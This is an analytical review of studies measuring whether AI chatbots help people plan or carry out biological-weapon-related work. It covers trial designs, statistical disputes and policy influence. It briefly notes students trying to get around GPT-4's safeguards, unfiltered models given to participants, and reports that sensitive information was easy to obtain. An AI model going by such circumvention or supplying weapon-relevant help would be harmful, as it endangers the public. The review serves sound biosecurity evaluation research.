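The experts' larger gains may not mean that chatbots help experts more than beginners, because the students used the standard version of GPT-4 and the experts used an unrestricted one. By one count, refusals appeared in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts', and some students lost time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI could have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals by giving some of the experts the standard version. It could not reasonably have given students the unrestricted version, because it considered that version too sensitive for anyone but vetted experts.

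The grading may have hidden some of the help that GPT-4 gave. Participants who missed an early step in part of a task received no points for the later steps in that part. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. OpenAI reasoned that a person who fails at a basic step cannot succeed at the next one. This grading makes sense as a measure of danger, but it makes partial improvements harder to detect.

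### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures in each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes up to 50 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, a significant result where there is no real difference. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, one would expect two or three false positives in 50 comparisons.

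The Bonferroni correction guards against this. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term, gives the example of a study with five comparisons, where the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 25 per cent. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by five, to 0.01, brings the overall risk back to 5 per cent or less. For 50 comparisons the threshold would be 0.001. A stricter threshold also makes the study more likely to miss real differences (false negatives).

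None of OpenAI's comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. He thought the company had made its product look safer than the data suggested, probably by accident. He called for a larger study with a single pre-registered test.

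Marcus is persuasive about the main question, but two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If chance had put more of the capable biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on every task, so the five results are not independent, as coin flips are.

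Marcus also highlighted one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it, and called this a fourfold increase in success. If chance alone had divided the five successful experts between the groups, a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur about one time in six. Marcus had picked the figure from a table of results for several tasks, and a correction for multiple comparisons is meant to discount striking figures found this way.

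Correcting for multiple comparisons is sound in general. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that every trial rank its outcomes in advance and base its conclusion on a primary one. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, for a journal on dental implants, gives similar advice, though it notes that critics find the Bonferroni correction too conservative. OpenAI listed five measures without naming a primary one. If it had then announced a significant gain in total accuracy, sceptics could have asked whether it would have chosen that measure if completeness had looked better.

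Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, explain why neither side can settle the matter by citing a general rule. They argue that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only where real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than false negatives. Skipping formal corrections is defensible when a study has one focused question and reports all its analyses with equal emphasis, but it is likely to mislead in a broad exploratory search. They often prefer a third option, statistical models that analyse related outcomes together and account for how they depend on each other.

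By that reasoning, the correction was suitable for claims about single tasks but too strict for the overall question of whether GPT-4 improved accuracy. OpenAI wrote that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives in this field, which seems inconsistent with its choice of method. But the uncorrected result is weaker than Marcus suggested. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only gains and accept weaker evidence of a gain than the more common two-sided tests do. It also tested two cohorts, each with its own chance of a false positive. The fairest reading is that the study found suggestive evidence of a modest gain among experts using an unrestricted model.

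### How easily could OpenAI have missed a real gain?

Besides the threshold, statistical power depends on the number of participants and on how widely their scores vary. Suppose that GPT-4 truly raises experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, meaning they typically lie about 2 points from the average. The standard deviation here is an assumption and not one of OpenAI's results. The standard error, which measures how far the observed difference between the groups tends to stray from the true one, is then:

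2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points

In a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, the observed difference must reach about twice the standard error, or 1.14 points, to count as significant. If the true gain were 0.88 points, the study would detect it only when chance raised the observed difference by at least a quarter of a point, which would happen about a third of the time.

| Test | Threshold | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points |
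|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0.05 | About 33 per cent |
| One-sided | 0.05 | About 46 per cent |
| One-sided, corrected for 50 comparisons | 0.001 | About 5 per cent |

OpenAI's footnote suggests that the real spread was somewhat smaller. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points and to a one-sided test, the standard deviation must have been below about 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the two-sided test would detect the gain slightly more than half the time. For students, under the original assumption, a true gain of 0.25 points would reach significance in only about 7 per cent of studies this size.

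The calculation shows that a null result was likely even if GPT-4 helped experts as much as the averages suggest, so the null result is weak evidence about whether it did. The true gain could have been zero, or twice the observed 0.88 points. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects.

According to *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, drug researchers conventionally accept a 10 or 20 per cent risk of missing a real effect, but the risk is often much higher in small early trials. Under the same assumptions as before, OpenAI would have needed about 80 experts in each group to reduce its own risk of missing a real effect to 20 per cent.

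Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want to reduce the chance of missing a real effect to 5 per cent in studies of dangerous capabilities, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That would take about 135 experts in each group. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and publishing both the raw and the corrected p-values. Their advice is in tension with the significance threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which protects against false alarms.

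### What the two null results rule out

In RAND's study, none of the 15 teams produced a workable plan in seven weeks, with or without the chatbots of summer 2023. This finding does not depend on the control group. The comparison between the groups also makes a large average benefit unlikely. For the two chatbots combined, a gain of more than about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale fits the data poorly.

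That is a limited but useful finding, and RAND could have presented it more effectively. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to replace claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, in which they decide beforehand the largest effect that would make no practical difference and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If RAND had declared in advance that it would treat gains of less than one point as negligible, its combined results, though not those for LLM A alone, could have supported a claim that the chatbots' benefit was below that limit.

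OpenAI's study rules out less. If the standard deviation was 2 points, the confidence interval for the change in the experts' accuracy runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 2. Nobody had established whether a gain of 2 points would be dangerous. When OpenAI treated a score of 8 or more as a warning level, more participants reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the increases were not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that the field needed more research on where to set such levels.

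Both organisations summarised their findings more broadly than their study designs allowed. Walsh criticised RAND for concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, when it had examined only planning. He made a similar objection to OpenAI's reference to "biological threat creation", since its participants had only looked up and written down information. In the full RAND report, Mouton and colleagues are more careful, stating that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

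The two studies were also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific took part in both, as Peppin and colleagues noticed. Gryphon staff made up 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges in RAND's study, and they wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's. A mistake in Gryphon's view of what makes a plan dangerous could therefore have affected both results, though its involvement does not suggest that anything went wrong.

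Neither study shows what people could do with an unrestricted chatbot that also has tools such as web browsing. RAND's chatbots had safeguards, and OpenAI switched off GPT-4's tools for security reasons. A later planning study, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), filled part of this gap. Meta compared teams that used Llama 3 models with web search and the ability to run code against teams that had only the internet. This study also found no significant uplift. Meta had calculated in advance how many participants it needed and considered its sample sufficient, but Vaccaro and colleagues list the study among those with too little statistical power.

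The models were several months old when the results appeared. The conversations that RAND quotes date from August and September 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that such studies usually assess one model at a time, so the question has to be asked again for each new model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published more than two years later, still cites both null results and describes them as limited evidence of a substantial increase in capability. That description is accurate for the models tested, but it should not reassure anyone about their successors.

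Both studies were quick by the standards of medical research. RAND's teams worked for seven weeks, and RAND published the full results about four months after the latest conversation quoted in them. OpenAI's participants needed a median of about three hours. Random assignment and a control group evidently did not require years of work, and they made these studies far more informative than the exercises of 2023. Both studies had too few participants, and not only because of haste. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly because of cost and time, but also because every participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

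## What have the longer trials found since 2025, and how fast do their results age?

RAND, OpenAI and Meta had scored written work, so their results could not show whether a beginner can put a chatbot's advice into practice in a laboratory. By early 2025 the question had become pressing because AI models had begun to beat specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about practical problems in their own specialties. One of the people behind the Active Site trial wrote for METR that nobody knew how far such scores carried over to beginners doing laboratory work.

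### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew some theory. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

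Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory had all the equipment they needed, and staff gave them a goal for each task but no procedure. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before randomisation. The AI group could then use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. This avoids an ambiguity in RAND's study, where refusals may have hidden how much information the chatbots could provide. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

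The team's registered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group achieved it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent). The p-value was as high as 0.759 because the team tested only for a gain from AI, and the AI group did slightly worse.

Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
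|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference on the cell-growing task came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this is one favourable result among many secondary comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

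Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. (Active Site's shorter summary gives 16 of 17.) Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too, so the steps are no more independent than the five tasks in OpenAI's study. Still, the pattern suggests that chatbots helped people start and get further, even if few finished.

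Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Nine finishers among 153 people

When very few people succeed, luck strongly affects the comparison. If each person in a group of 76 has a 6.6 per cent chance of finishing, the number who finish will usually fall between one and nine. Hong and colleagues report a success-rate ratio of 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

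The team designed the trial to detect roughly a doubling of the success rate, and a doubling lies well inside that interval. Reliably detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate would take about 320 people in each group.

The same result is much more informative in percentage points. Calculated from the published counts, the interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The data clearly contradict the gain of more than 21 points that the team had planned for. The two descriptions are compatible because doubling a very low rate adds only a few successes. The trial clearly shows that most beginners with a chatbot could not do this work in eight weeks, but it doesn't show whether the small number of capable beginners has doubled, which is what an official worried about rare attackers needs to know.

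After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together in a statistical model. The model assumes that chatbots have a similar, though not identical, effect on each task, and allows for differences in participants' ability. Data from tasks that many people completed, such as growing cells, can therefore inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a 1.4-fold gain with AI, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range. The estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

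The core estimate is above 1, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, because the statistical model also uses results from the tasks where AI users did better. This is reasonable if chatbots help in much the same way across tasks, but less so if they advise well on growing cells and badly on assembling DNA, as the participants' transcripts suggested. The 1.4-fold figure suggests that some help is likely, but the trial could not determine how much.

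### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before anyone knew it. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would finish with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI.

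That 15-point gain is about twice the largest gain that fits the data comfortably, so the forecasters had good reason to change their minds even though the result was null. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest out, at 30 and 40 per cent. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but the virologists' error is a reason for caution about uplift claims that rest on expert judgement alone, as Anthropic's did in 2023.

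Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters evidently thought such an outbreak depends on much more than what beginners can do in eight weeks.

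### The price of the trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, or about $12,400 per participant. That is within the range for written tests of AI models in biology, two of which cost roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The post describes staffing as the greater obstacle, since the trial occupied four people for over a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so testing another model on participants already in the laboratory would have added little to the total.

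The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, no authority over the trial's design.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so most of the help came from models available at the start. Another six months passed before the paper appeared.

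RAND had taken about four months from the last chatbot conversation it quoted to full publication, so the much larger trial was only a little slower at that stage. Most of the extra time went into preparation. Long preparation makes policymakers wait longer for results, but the results do not start to age until participants begin work, because the team can choose its models just before the first session.

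### Wrong advice about DNA

One explanation for the null result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might not help beginners much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation against the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The study was a collaboration between the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND.

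They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them, which a chatbot with enough information should be able to work out. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis had coded 56 of them as choosing correctly, but only 12 succeeded, which would mean that nearly four in five of the people who knew what to do failed at the bench.

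But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Coded in the original analysis as requesting the right ones | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
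| Succeeded | 12 |

If only 29 people had a workable plan, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues traced much of the failure to wrong advice from the chatbots. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial could therefore well find more uplift.

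The correction is convincing as far as it goes, because what people used measures their choice better than what they requested. Hong and colleagues had already noted part of the problem, reporting that the models often produced incorrect sequences and materials for this task. The METR post also listed searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice as one problem that future trials would have to solve.

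More than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. Their 41 per cent success rate may also overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because people who chose well were probably more careful in general. The counts also cover only the AI group. Measuring how much the bad advice reduced uplift would require the same counts for the internet-only group, whose members had to make the same choices and succeeded slightly more often.

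By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had followed a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32 per cent of the group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet-only group. This would have been a substantial gain on one task, though participants still needed two others to complete the core.

SecureBio had taken a position in this debate before the reanalysis. Several people from SecureBio had co-authored the papers on the classroom exercise and the hackathon of 2023. Nine days before the reanalysis, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse. In their view, people use "tacit knowledge" to cover everything from manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing unfamiliar failures,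 which takes years.

The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded. But only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three core tasks, each of which was simpler than a complete project. Beginners may learn basic skills easily one at a time but still struggle to combine them within eight weeks.

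The episode also shows that large samples and random assignment do not prevent mistakes in explaining a result. The trial was pre-registered and its assessors did not know who had used AI, yet nobody published a corrected account of this step until November 2026, more than fourteen months after the last session. The correction changed the explanation but not the main result. Policymakers need the explanation to judge whether the result will hold for the next model.

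### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a smaller laboratory study. Its ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model older than the leading ones in the Active Site trial, and five had the internet alone.

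On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it describes only two finishers in the internet-only group, one on each attempt. With either count, groups of five are too small to show whether ChatGPT helped.

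Experts also helped stuck participants in both groups, so the success rates do not measure what people could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study an underpowered pilot and say the results are consistent with uplift.

They go further and argue that uplift studies should give up on formal significance tests, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed records of where and how AI helps. The Active Site trial is a good argument against abandoning the tests, since it ruled out the gain that most forecasters expected, which no study of ten people could have done. The reanalysis supports keeping detailed records, because without transcripts and notebooks nobody could have distinguished poor technique from bad advice.

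The pilot also gave a small example of how quickly such findings become outdated. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1.

### Larger gains on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports much larger effects. Researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without chatbots. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming problems, and most completed one task each.

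The abstract says that beginners with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This is still a large gain and very unlikely to be due to chance, but beginners with chatbots got more than four in five answers wrong.

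The beginners beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so these results don't show that the beginners had become more capable than experts.

Chatbots working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, which helps explain why the gains were so much larger than in the laboratory. A chatbot can supply the whole answer to a written question, so the person only has to accept it, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the work and notice when the advice is wrong.

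The other concerns a long design task, the only set of problems on which chatbots brought no gain. Beginners scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that chatbots help largely by finding the right source, which doesn't help people who already have it. Their evidence is thin, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

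On safeguards, the study's abstract reports that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information. But the analysis counted everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, including people who simply did not mention it. The results on the written questions also came from just ten people. Each served as their own comparison, which makes the estimate more precise for those ten, but it is weaker evidence about beginners in general than the number of answers might suggest.

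### What the developers found

AI companies have run trials on their own models, often before release. Anthropic's trials with beginners in 2025 found that its models gave noticeable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, this was one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The same paper describes earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic therefore acted on statistically weak evidence. If the alarm was false, the product would be more restricted than necessary, but the company could relax the restrictions later.

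Anthropic also tested people with doctoral-level training in biology. In 2025 it reported that they were about twice as successful at a written task on reconstructing a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026 it reported average scores of 0.64 with a newer Claude model and 0.37 without one, a statistically significant difference, but graders did not consider the best plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own models in both cases, and the tasks involved no laboratory work.

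Gupta and colleagues published a much larger planning study in July 2026, which Amazon ran on a model it had not yet released. More than 500 people with a little relevant education wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 of them worked on biology. One group used only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help.

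For biology, the study found no material uplift. To count as material, an improvement had to remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and reach 10 per cent of the scale on at least one measure. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. The gain among OpenAI's experts in 2024, 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, would have been just too small to qualify. Amazon's null result for biology therefore means that the gains did not meet a strict definition, and the headline may leave out smaller gains.

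The model did exceed the limit for radiological weapons. Amazon retrained it and changed its filters, and the new version stayed within the limits in a further test. Large studies can evidently fit into a release process when participants spend a day or two writing plans instead of eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Do slow trials find little effect?

The studies since 2025 do not fit the pattern that the best-known studies alone might suggest, in which quick exercises raise alarms and slow trials then find little.

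| Study | AI system | Participants | Task | With AI, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | 10 beginners | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | Models of mid-2025 | 153 beginners | Three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Models of 2025 | 57 beginners | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | About 17% against 5% correct |
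| Anthropic, 2026 | A newer Claude model | Biologists with doctoral-level training | Written plans | 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased Amazon model | About 140 people with some education in biology | Written plans in one or two days | No material uplift in biology |

A study's duration by itself predicts very little about its result. The written part of the computer-based study lasted two months, about as long as the Active Site trial, and found a large gain. OpenAI's 2024 study took participants only a few hours and had a null result.

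The summary does hold for beginners working in a laboratory with models from mid-2025. But only one large trial tested that combination, and it was the slowest and most expensive study in the table. Because the trial combined a long duration, practical tasks, inexperienced participants and older models, it cannot show by itself which of these factors kept the effect small.

Comparison with the other studies suggests most clearly that the size of the effect depends on the task. Chatbots have brought larger gains in on-screen tasks than in laboratory work, and working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Written tasks do not guarantee a large effect either, as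 Amazon's result for biology shows.

Training probably matters too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with a university education in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's results with biologists fit this idea. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience in biology gained more, but they could check only one task, and all their participants had relatively little experience. A large laboratory trial with trained biologists would test the idea properly, but the METR post points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

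The effect of better models is hard to isolate because hardly anyone has repeated the same study with a newer model. Biologists using GPT-4 made modest gains in early 2024, and biologists using Claude made larger gains in 2025 and 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic used different tasks and scoring.

Much of the confusion comes from treating all of these studies as answers to one question. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. For the Active Site trial, that would be something like "the effect of mid-2025 chatbots on completing three laboratory tasks, for beginners with all equipment provided,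 compared with the internet alone". This is too long for a headline, but a legislator who reads it will not assume the result applies to trained biologists or to the models of 2026.

### Which results last

A null result goes out of date when a better model appears. A finding that a model helps people usually lasts longer, since later models will probably help at least as much. If a company runs the model on its own servers, safeguards can still overturn that finding, as Amazon's second test showed. If the model were open-weight, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

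Users change over time, as models do. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a chatbot, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the chatbots more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues expect beginners to get more out of chatbots as they become familiar with them, but warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

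Other parts of the trial should stay useful for longer. Experts had disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work without AI, and the trial measured this. A future trial will still need its own control group, because online resources change and search engines now include AI-generated answers. But its designers will know which tasks are too hard for almost everyone, and can choose outcomes that more people can reach. They can also record what participants actually used, which would have prevented this trial's most important coding error.

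After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that in a repeat of the trial, 7 per cent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Half of the 2026 predictions were between 6 and 7.5 per cent, which is close agreement for people who had just been surprised. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back. The METR post calls for such trials about twice a year, but as of early December 2026 no repeat with newer models appears to be public.

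## Did the early evidence change policy?

Officials can cite a study without acting on it, and a study can appear just before a decision they have already made. Showing that a study changed a decision requires evidence that officials would otherwise have decided differently, such as a draft they altered after reading it. Public records rarely contain such evidence. Citations and dates are much easier to find, so people tend to treat them as proof of influence.

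### Two hearings in the summer of 2023

The US House science committee held a hearing on AI on 22 June 2023, the month Soice and colleagues published their classroom exercise. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023), members and witnesses spent much of the two hours on copyright, jobs, competition with China and self-driving vehicles. Biological weapons came up once, when Jason Matheny, RAND's president, mentioned them together with cyber weapons and disinformation in answer to a member's question about how to keep basic research open without endangering national security. He recommended red-teaming the largest models before anyone released them openly, because an open release could not be undone. No one at the hearing mentioned a study of uplift.

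When a member asked that day how patients could have confidence in medical AI, Matheny recommended controlled tests in which "the comparison arm is current practice". RAND applied the same principle to biological weapons in the study it ran that summer, but the committee did not hear about it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system for AI.

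Biological weapons were much more prominent in a Senate hearing on 25 July, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that some steps in making such weapons depend on knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Fox News quoted him as saying that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those tools, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the steps within two to three years. He said Anthropic had briefed government officials, who had all found the results disquieting.

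The senators had no way to examine the evidence behind this forecast. Anthropic published its summary of the tests only after the hearing, and the summary included no scores or comparison group. The testimony still had an immediate effect on the discussion. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that the time might be shorter, according to The Washington Times (2023). Amodei's estimate had been "two to three years." This influence on a senator's words is easier to document than influence on a law, and the committee was already looking to write rules for AI before Amodei spoke.

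### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Biden signed the order two weeks after RAND's interim report. The White House had announced in July that it was preparing one, so much of the drafting had probably happened before the report came out. The order mentions no uplift study. Its drafters may still have learned of unpublished results, including Anthropic's, through private briefings, which leave few public records.

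The order's reporting rules are closer to Matheny's testimony than to any recommendation based on an uplift study. He had suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and the order set its general threshold at the same number. He had also proposed reports on very large computing clusters and checks on the customers of cloud-computing companies, and the order contained versions of both. Matheny had previously led White House policy on technology and national security, so he and the drafters may have drawn on the same ideas. The number of operations indicates how large a model is, but nobody had measured how it relates to uplift.

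For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Scientists use such models to design proteins and other molecules. None of the 2023 exercises had tested one, so the exercises are an unlikely source for this rule.

The order mostly called for more evidence on the dangers of chatbots. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop biological and other weapons, and it commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on open-weight models. This was a sensible response because the 2023 evidence gave reason to investigate uplift but was too weak to show whether it existed.

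President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in a single document that cancelled many of his predecessor's orders. Nothing in that history suggests that the null results of 2024 influenced the decision.

### SecureBio's advice to the standards agency

NIST, the federal standards agency, had asked the public for advice on its duties under the order. SecureBio replied on 2 February 2024, eight days after RAND announced its full results and two days after OpenAI published its study. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), who wrote the submission, had all worked on the hackathon paper. They cited both new studies and wrote that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk" but were advancing rapidly.

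This was a prompt and fair use of evidence that did not support their earlier alarm. They were also careful with the hackathon, citing it only for a proposal that developers test each new model twice before release, once with its safeguards and once after retraining to remove them. If only the retrained version crossed a danger threshold, standards might bar the developer from releasing the weights. The hackathon supports testing both versions.

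The null results changed how SecureBio described existing models but had little visible effect on its recommendations. It still asked for rigorous testing before release, because it expected later models to be more dangerous. That position is consistent, but a null result for existing models is hardly evidence against it. Esvelt and colleagues recommended measures that detect gradual improvement, so that a dangerous ability would not seem to appear suddenly.

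Esvelt and colleagues noted that RAND and OpenAI had compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet. Yet they did not include a control group when they listed what NIST should require of red-teaming exercises. They asked for testers with varied expertise, freedom for those testers to be creative, and automated methods to make testing cheaper. An agency could have followed all of this advice and still repeated the main weakness of the 2023 exercises, which was the lack of a control group.

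NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024. The agency summarised recent research as finding that chatbots gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, but it kept biological weapons on its list of risks. In this case, the null results affected how an official document described the risk at the time. NIST received many submissions, so SecureBio's influence on the wording is unclear.

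### Open models and California's SB 1047

The Commerce Department published its report on open-weight models on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting such models at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The department based its judgement on marginal risk, the danger that open-weight models add beyond what people can already do with other technology. Critics had also asked about marginal risk in response to the exercises of 2023.

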